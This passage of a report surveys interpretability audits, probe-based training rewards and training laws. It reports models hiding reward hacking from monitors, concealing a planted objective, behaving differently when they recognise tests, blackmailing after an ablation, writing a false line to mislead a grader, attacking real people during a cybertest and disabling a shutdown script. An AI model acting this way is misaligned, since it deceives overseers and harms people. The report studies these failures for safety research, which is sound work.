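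The most accessible evidence on this approach comes from inoculation prompting, which supplies the unwanted trait through the prompt instead of the activations. One paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), recommends it over steering because it is simpler to apply. Another *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), published the same month, tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in general. In three settings, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the general malice compared with the same fine-tuning without it, and the models still learned the narrow task.

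Others have found drawbacks. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that preventative steering and inoculation prompting make it harder for a model to learn the narrow task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, but finds that some of the remaining misalignment can be tied to particular contexts. When the inoculation prompt was used again after training, the bad behaviour could be stronger than in a model trained without inoculation. The pirate calculation has a similar weakness, since the trait returns whenever something supplies the missing 1. Tests that never use the triggering prompt could miss the returning behaviour.

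Goodfire says it has algorithms that select lessons without causing these workarounds, at least in its experiments so far. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the company was withholding some details for commercial and safety reasons. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises a platform for this kind of design but gives no measurements. The company has published one detailed experiment, which uses a different method.

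### Rewards from a model's own activations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models generate. Checking claims with a strong model and a web search is slow and expensive. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is doubtful, and a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can extract it with little compute.

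Prasad and colleagues had Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT answer long factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched the web and labelled each claim as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the researchers used these scores to train Gemma by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The scoring probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training couldn't change the activations they read for a given text.

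The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This number covers much more than the effect of training:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from putting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

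The full result also required the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes could pick the best. With the same monitoring and corrections but no further training, the original model showed a reduction of roughly 31%, so changing the weights accounted for only part of the improvement.

The side effects were small. Most benchmark scores moved by a point or less, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't just learned to make fewer claims. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing them with Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

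The scoring probes still worked after training. They chose equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, although this comparison used a single training run. Of the claims the monitoring system flagged in the trained model, 85% were false. But it caught only 56 of every 100 false claims, of which it corrected about 12, retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

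All seven researchers work at Goodfire, and they used Gemini both to produce the training labels and to grade the final answers. They checked many of the labels by hand, but a replication by another group with a different grader would make the result much stronger.

### Does training on a detector ruin it?

Many safety researchers object to rewarding a model for not setting off a detector, because the model may learn to evade the detector and keep the behaviour. The fault would then remain, and the detector would no longer reveal it. This matters especially to those who hope to audit finished models by reading their internals.

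Suppose a model represents "I am making this up" with two activations, both equal to 1, and a probe reads only the first. If training sends gradients back through the probe, they identify the first activation as the one to lower. It falls to 0 while the second stays at 1, so the model still makes things up but the probe no longer detects it.

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can have a similar effect. The Cognitive Revolution recounts an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to exploit flaws in its tasks. The model cheated less at first, but with more training it cheated again and no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

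Goodfire's first reply is that the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, which reads only the text that the model in training writes. The model in training therefore gets no reward for changing its activations to evade the probe, and has to write different text to change its score. Training could still reward it for false statements that the probe rates as true, but fooling the probe this way is harder to learn from a single score than from gradients that show which changes would work.

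The hallucination experiment gives this reply limited support. McGrath reports that the probe kept working for as long as the researchers trained the model, but that they stopped when the model started to become incoherent. We therefore don't know whether a more stable model would eventually have learned to fool the probe. The researchers could also use Gemini to look up the claims and detect whether the probe had stopped working, but many safety problems don't allow such a check. For example, nobody can look up whether a model is being deceptive.

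Goodfire also proposes using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. The training tools have to run all the time, so they must use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A final inspection happens once, so it can use slower methods, including AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire acknowledges that the two sets of tools may rest on the same assumptions. If both assume superposition, for example, training that hides a behaviour from one set could also hide it from the other. Goodfire describes the proposal as hypothetical, and none of the experiments above tests it.

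McGrath said that people should not yet use these methods on the most advanced models, and that he would first want evidence that the methods don't make it harder for auditors to find problems. His colleague Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, advised against using them to make a model less deceptive. Their critics would agree with both points, but the two sides disagree about whether research on low-stakes problems will lead to methods that are safe for serious ones.

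Gradient routing lets engineers use a detector without rewarding a model for evading it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adds two small sets of weights to a model, one to keep and one to delete. When the detector finds unintended behaviour during training, only the weights marked for deletion learn from that example. The reward stays the same, so the model gains no extra reward by hiding the behaviour. But the weights to be kept can also learn from examples the detector misses, so the method still depends on a good detector, or on absorption to make up for a poor one.

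## Checking large models by reading their internals

When an auditor searches a finished model and finds no faults, the model may be fine or the search may have been poor. Researchers can tell which only if they know what faults the model has. So in an auditing game, they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it.

### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They used a model trained on the claim that reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, have fixed biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model tailored its answers to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found this hidden objective.

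The techniques from that game included sparse autoencoders and methods that don't require reading the internals, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. With four teams and a mixture of tools, the score alone doesn't show how much reading the internals helped. Researchers also can't repeat the game with people who already know the answer.

AuditBench replaces the people with an AI agent, so researchers can rerun it repeatedly. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One makes the model subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Training one model for each combination gave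 56 models.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many openings, which the audited model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The audited model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
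| Prefilling with a helper | The audited model has to begin its answers with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honest answers to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the models' internals. Five others do, and they helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

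Some tools helped much more with particular models than the averages suggest. With only chat, the agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it did so in 8, because the autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments, so the agent knew what to ask about. But prefilling and text completion with a helper each reached 15. None of the internal tools helped the agent find the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

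Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the agent didn't follow up on it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering did harm by making models admit to faults they didn't have. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

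Reading a model's internals may also seem useful when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by using models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method. When they were misleading or missing, methods that use gradients to trace what influenced an answer added some information. This case matters more for safety because an unsafe model may not explain itself truthfully.

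Planted faults may not represent natural ones well. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits by questioning were more successful when the models talked more readily about their planted bias (a correlation of 0.79), and this readiness depended on how researchers had trained them. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make internal tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

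### Turning an activation into a description

Anthropic has since developed two tools that turn activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the residual stream at one token and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

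‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the pair's error is 0.15, the descriptions account for 70% of the variation. The trained versions reached 60 to 80%.

This formula does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which gave them a readable style to start from. The copies could still have developed a private code that hid information in the choice of words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the descriptions' plain meaning.

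The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit added no words about preferring odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the word for the answer more likely.

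However, the descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than claims that appear once. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test these rules of thumb only on claims about the text, because a claim about what the model suspects can't be checked by reading the text.

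*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, stresses the deeper problem that the verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may infer things the activation doesn't contain. The researchers acknowledge this. For example, an activation might encode only "bug report for the Django project", but a verbaliser that knows a famous coding test made of such reports could write that the model has recognised the test.

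### Words a model is ready to use

The second tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that an activation tends to make the model write, now or later. For an activation h, the list comes from

softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

J is a table of how a small change at this layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. W_U is the model's own last step, which scores every word in the vocabulary. Of the other two operations, one rescales the numbers and the other turns the scores into probabilities.

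Because the lens averages across prompts, it can pick up words the model isn't about to write. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the score for "fake" by 3 in one prompt and by 0 in two others. The average is 1, so the lens links that direction to "fake" in all three. The J-space is the paper's name for the part of a model's activity that a few such words can express.

To test the lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered, and when they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" one, the model said rugby. They then tried similar swaps with a broader representation of each concept, split into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the remainder made up about 93%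 of the representation's variance.

The lens also found traces of the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. However, the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to guess that they mattered.

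In a harder, blind test on the same model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent look for the cause of the misbehaviour. The agent did better with their descriptions than without them and, unlike agents in earlier work, could succeed without access to the training data. According to a summary by Noqta, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the alternatives.

### Audits before release

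Internal evidence has changed a developer's conclusions about a model it was about to release. In Anthropic's usual tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

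The J-space researchers later examined one such test in detail, in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers ablated the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional".

| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
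| Runs in which the model said it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Recognising the test was therefore part of what had kept the model from blackmail. Even after the ablation, the model refused in 167 runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so it had other reasons to refuse. The scenario was in fact fictional, which means the ablation removed a true belief. The 7% blackmail rate is for an altered model in one artificial situation and isn't an estimate of how often the released model would blackmail anyone.

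A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted Opus 4.6 as aware if any of them referred to a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, by this measure, the model was aware in 26% of the problems from one coding benchmark. Noqta reports under 1% for real conversations with users. The low figure matters because taking 50 descriptions gives the method 50 chances to flag a conversation wrongly. If it wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of ordinary conversations.

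In other audits, readouts helped find the cause of a fault that testers had already noticed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that, well before it replied, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

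Another case shows that a readout can easily mislead. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions of its internals referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method based on sparse autoencoder features supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied mostly on its own result.

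In what seems to be the same scenario, the J-lens showed "hiding" before the calculator had returned the wrong number. The J-space paper attributes the word to the instructions, which had said that users couldn't see the calculator's output. Someone who read only the word list could have reported a plan to deceive.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, looks worse. During training, it was instructed not to use macros (small programs inside a document) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its work stating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about how the work would be graded and meant the line to mislead the grader. Anyone who checked the work could see that the line was false, so the descriptions added evidence about the motive, which is the hardest kind of claim to verify.

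In all of these cases, Anthropic built the readouts, trained the models and judged the results itself. It has released the code, along with trained verbalisers for several open models, so others can now test the method.

### Replaying an incident

Investigators can also learn a lot without reading a model's internals. In July 2026, models attacked real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

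Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the real incident as a simulation, watched what the model did and asked it about the limits of its task. As in the real incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

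Comparing the model's statements with its actions gave strong evidence that its stated justification was unreliable, without requiring a theory of its internals. The comparison can't show whether the model represented the people as simulated during the attack. A readout of its internals might, but the word "fictional" in that readout would be hard to interpret, because recognising a fiction made Sonnet 4.5 behave better in the blackmail test, while Mythos 5 used the same idea to justify an attack in AISI's simulations. AISI's researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

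Google DeepMind's team used a similar method when Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been told to finish a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. They had planned to try internal methods if this failed, but did not need to.

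### Pragmatic or ambitious

That experience is part of why the team changed direction. After the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried them on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. To see whether a detector had learned the right thing, they tested it on datasets and jailbreaks kept out of its training.

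An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was almost perfect even on the new material. A detector based on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training examples. A detector based on about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the task needed.

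The features did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Without that discovery, the linear probes might have learned the formatting, so the comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods work about as well for finding such flaws.

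Nanda, who leads the team, says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. The bias against AI regulation in AuditBench fits the first of these claims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers choose a task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and measure success on that task. Its main example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which subtracting one direction was enough and autoencoders did no better.

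Leo Gao, of OpenAI's sparse-circuits team, still wants complete understanding and compares it to using a debugger. A programmer without one adds lines that print a few values and guesses the rest, often wrongly. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and see everything, which can reveal wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that future AI may differ greatly from today's models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

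Critics reply that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. Gao's side can respond that nobody needs to, as long as someone can answer any particular question about the model. But to be sure of even one answer, a researcher has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. This is difficult in practice. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads take over when researchers ablate the main ones. Nanda once hoped for full understanding too, but Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that Nanda no longer sees a path to knowing deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

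Judging research by practical tasks also has a drawback. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who study a model's internals do extra work and are then compared with researchers who don't study them. Projects survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post wrote that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would be used.

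The post partly anticipates this by accepting that some researchers should follow their curiosity and by counting a prediction that could fail as a practical task. By that standard the bracket-counting circuit was a success, because it led to a correct prediction of which lists the model would get wrong. The post is less convincing about time. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working, which favours ideas that show results quickly. Attempts to fully understand a large model are unlikely to do so.

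### Why a clean audit proves so little

Both sides can cite faults people have found. Showing that a model has no serious fault is much harder, and a little arithmetic shows why.

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of such faults (the best rate in AuditBench) without ever raising a false alarm. The chance that a model has a fault after a clean audit is

(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

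For the hardest group of models in AuditBench, where the average success rate was 22.2%, the chance falls only from 10% to about 8%.

Repeating the audit helps if each attempt has an independent chance of finding the fault. Five clean audits, each with a 58% chance of detection, would then reduce the risk to about 0.15%. But if the tools always find some faults and always miss others, the risk stays at 4.5% however often the auditor repeats them. Nobody knows the detection rate for natural faults, because measuring it would require a list of the faults that audits had missed.

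A positive finding usually gives the auditor something to check, but a clean readout doesn't. The suspicion about Opus 4.6 and Russian, for example, pointed to a kind of training example, and the training data contained such examples. The part that a tool can't read may also be more important than its size suggests. Natural language autoencoders leave 20 to 40% of the variation in activations unexplained, while in the J-lens experiments only 6 to 7% of a concept's variance controlled nearly all of what the model reported. The J-space paper suggests that a well-practised harmful plan might not pass through the words its lens can read.

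A clean readout is even weaker evidence if developers have used the same readout as a reward in training. Even without such training, a detector can pass its tests for the wrong reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would get a perfect score on models that have such thoughts, but miss a model that deceives people without them.

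## Laws of training as design rules

Auditors study one finished model at a time. Researchers can also study training itself, including how fast the loss falls and how the settings should change as a network grows. They can answer such questions without knowing what any part of the network computes, much as an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

Simon and colleagues call this kind of theory learning mechanics. They want it to predict averages over many weights and examples, in numbers that an experiment could refute. Unlike a proof, it would not give worst-case guarantees. They argue that it is starting to emerge after the technology it explains, as thermodynamics did after steam engines.

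### Five lines of evidence

Their case rests on five bodies of research:

- Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity.
- A few overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple formulas.
- Engineers can calculate some hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) instead of searching for them.
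- Networks with different designs often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a and b, shows what an exact solution looks like. Suppose the right output is s times the input, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and both weights start at the same tiny value. If the training steps are very small, the product u = ab grows at the rate

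2u(s − u)

While u is small, this is about 2su, so the product grows exponentially, and faster when s is larger. A network of this kind with several patterns to learn therefore learns the strongest first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, though the exact solution doesn't prove that they must.

Another regularity is that training is stable only while the curvature of the loss is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The one-weight network from the start of this report has the loss (2w − 6)², whose curvature is 8, and each training step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 8η. With η = 0.1, that factor is 0.2, and w quickly approaches 3. With η = 0.3, it is −1.4, so w jumps from 1 to 5.8 to −0.92 and keeps getting further from 3.

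A large network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. When researchers train a typical network on its whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can explain fairly precisely why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks. The 2/η value matches experiments well enough that choosing the learning rate for such a run also roughly determines how sharply the loss curves where training ends.

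### Why a wider network needs a smaller learning rate

Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trying several. Each trial on a large model takes a lot of compute, so they would like to find the rate on a small model and reuse it. This fails when the network is set up in the standard way, because the best rate changes with the width, the number of neurons in a layer. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules that corrects for this.

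A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the total grows only as √n. Engineers therefore give the starting weights a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the total near 1 at any width.

The changes made by training don't cancel in the same way. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by about η whether its gradient is large or small. The direction of each move depends on the sign of that weight's input. If the network sees the same input again, all n changes push the total the same way:

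change in the total ≈ n × η × average size of an input

Suppose the average size is 1 and η = 0.001 works well at width 256. Each step then changes the total by about 0.256. At width 4,096 the same rate would change it by about 4.1, which is several times the total itself and would probably make training unstable. Since 4,096 is 16 times 256, μP divides the rate by 16, to 0.0000625, and the change is 0.256 again. The rule for hidden layers is

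η(n) = η(base) × n(base)/n

*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) gives the principle behind it, which is that one step should change these totals by an amount that doesn't depend on width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes the same problem using the ratio of update size to weight size. Under the standard set-up, this ratio drifts as the network widens, so engineers have to search for the learning rate again at each scale.

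The division by width applies to Adam and similar optimisers. With plain gradient descent, whose steps, unlike Adam's, depend on the size of the gradient, μP keeps the learning rate constant as width grows.

μP also shrinks the starting weights of the last layer, from a typical size of 1/√n to 1/n. With the larger weights, an extremely wide network can fit its data while its hidden activations barely change. Theorists call this lazy training. With the smaller weights, the hidden layers have to change for the output to change, and the network learns features. In this respect a law of training does reach the network's insides, because it tells an engineer whether a very wide network will form new features at all. It doesn't tell anyone which ones.

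### How well the rule holds

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 by training transformers of several widths on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the standard set-up, but stayed nearly constant under μP. They could therefore find a good learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one.

Later work mostly supports the rule. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the rate transfers in networks with many layers but no ReLUs or other nonlinear steps. *LpWM* (2026), which trains networks to predict how their surroundings will change, finds that the rate usually transfers across widths. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) found μP useful for networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, but training became clearly unstable when the researchers carried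 the rate over to large networks, which is the case the rule is meant for.

Another limit is that the transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, according to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). To make it last, engineers also have to adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

Even the exponent can change. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studies a transformer variant that keeps its weights and activations at fixed lengths, and concludes that the learning rate should fall as width to the power −3/4. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 would then mean dividing the rate by 8 instead of 16. The exponent depends on how closely the changes in the weights line up with the inputs. Their effect grows as n if they line up fully and as √n if they don't line up at all. The paper assumes alignment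 halfway between these cases, partly because that assumption gave the best transfer and agreed with measurements. Experiments therefore helped to choose the exponent in a rule whose form came from theory.

Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematics behind μP describes networks approaching infinite width, and doesn't fully explain why the best learning rate stabilizes at the much smaller widths used in practice. Still, μP is more useful to engineers than most ideas about how networks learn, because it predicts a learning rate before an expensive run starts, and the run can show that the prediction was wrong.

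### Scaling laws

μP says how to train a network of a given size. Scaling laws help to decide the size. A common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers train many small models and choose E, A, B, α and β to fit the results.

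Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, because each weight takes part in a few operations for every token. With a fixed budget, a bigger model therefore means less data. Suppose, in convenient units, that A and B are 1, both exponents are 1/3, and the budget allows N × D = 64.

| Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
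| 4 | 16 | 0.63 + 0.40 = 1.03 |
| 1 | 64 | 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

When the exponents are equal, the even split is best, so a budget four times as large should go toward twice the weights and twice the tokens. The gains are slow, however, and halving the loss above E in this example takes 64 times the computation.

The third row shows why companies depart from the optimum. That model has half as many weights as the best one, so it takes about half as much computation to run, yet its loss is only slightly higher. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that leading models are trained up to 100 times past the optimum that Hoffmann and colleagues found, to save computation when the models are used.

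These laws are measured regularities. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponents. Some theorists point to patterns in the data, others to superposition, and the architecture and optimiser may matter too. No theory can reliably predict the exponents of a realistic system before someone measures them. Kepler's laws similarly described the planets accurately before anyone could derive them. Engineers can't tell from a fitted formula alone when it will fail.

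### The 2026 pretraining-loss record

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

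Extending the old line would have given a badly wrong forecast, and a fixed scaling law wouldn't have helped much. If computation grows by the same factor each year, the law predicts that the loss above E shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the yearly drops should get smaller.

However, the graph plots loss against release date rather than computation, so it doesn't show that the formula itself broke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and caught up on size. If so, the slow years were as unusual as the fast ones. The measurements are also in doubt because OpenAI changed how its models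 split text into tokens during this period and, as it admits, the test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely that the bend is an artefact.

Better methods clearly move the curve, whose fitted constants belong to one recipe of data, architecture and optimiser. Patel and Han trained small models with the published recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest compute budget, using the better data was equivalent to using 12 times the computation, and using the better recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times. They had to compare the models on easy question-answering tests, because the loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

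Estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggest that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of roughly three to four each year. If so, a scaling law measured two years ago would overstate the computation needed today by a factor of 9 to 16. Scaling laws are much more reliable for comparing model sizes within one training recipe than for predicting how the next recipe will perform.

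### What the loss leaves out

Pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be straight after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general index of capability as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, makes the same distinction between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

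Pachocki suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but point out that loss can easily be a poor guide to ability. A model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text a probability of 0.

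Models that use different mechanisms can also have the same training loss. Wang and Murfet's bracket models could fit their training data with either of two rules, and no one could work out from a law of training loss which rule a model had learned. Averages also hide rare behaviour, so a dangerous disposition could appear or disappear without visibly changing the loss curve. If a fault adds 10 to the loss on one token in a billion, the average rises by 0.00000001, whereas the loss moved by 0.022 even in OpenAI's slow years.

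Simon and colleagues accept much of this. They compare learning mechanics, their own subject, to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they place learning mechanics furthest from psychology. Meaningful categories are hard to put into equations. For example, nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it.

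### What theorists offer interpretability

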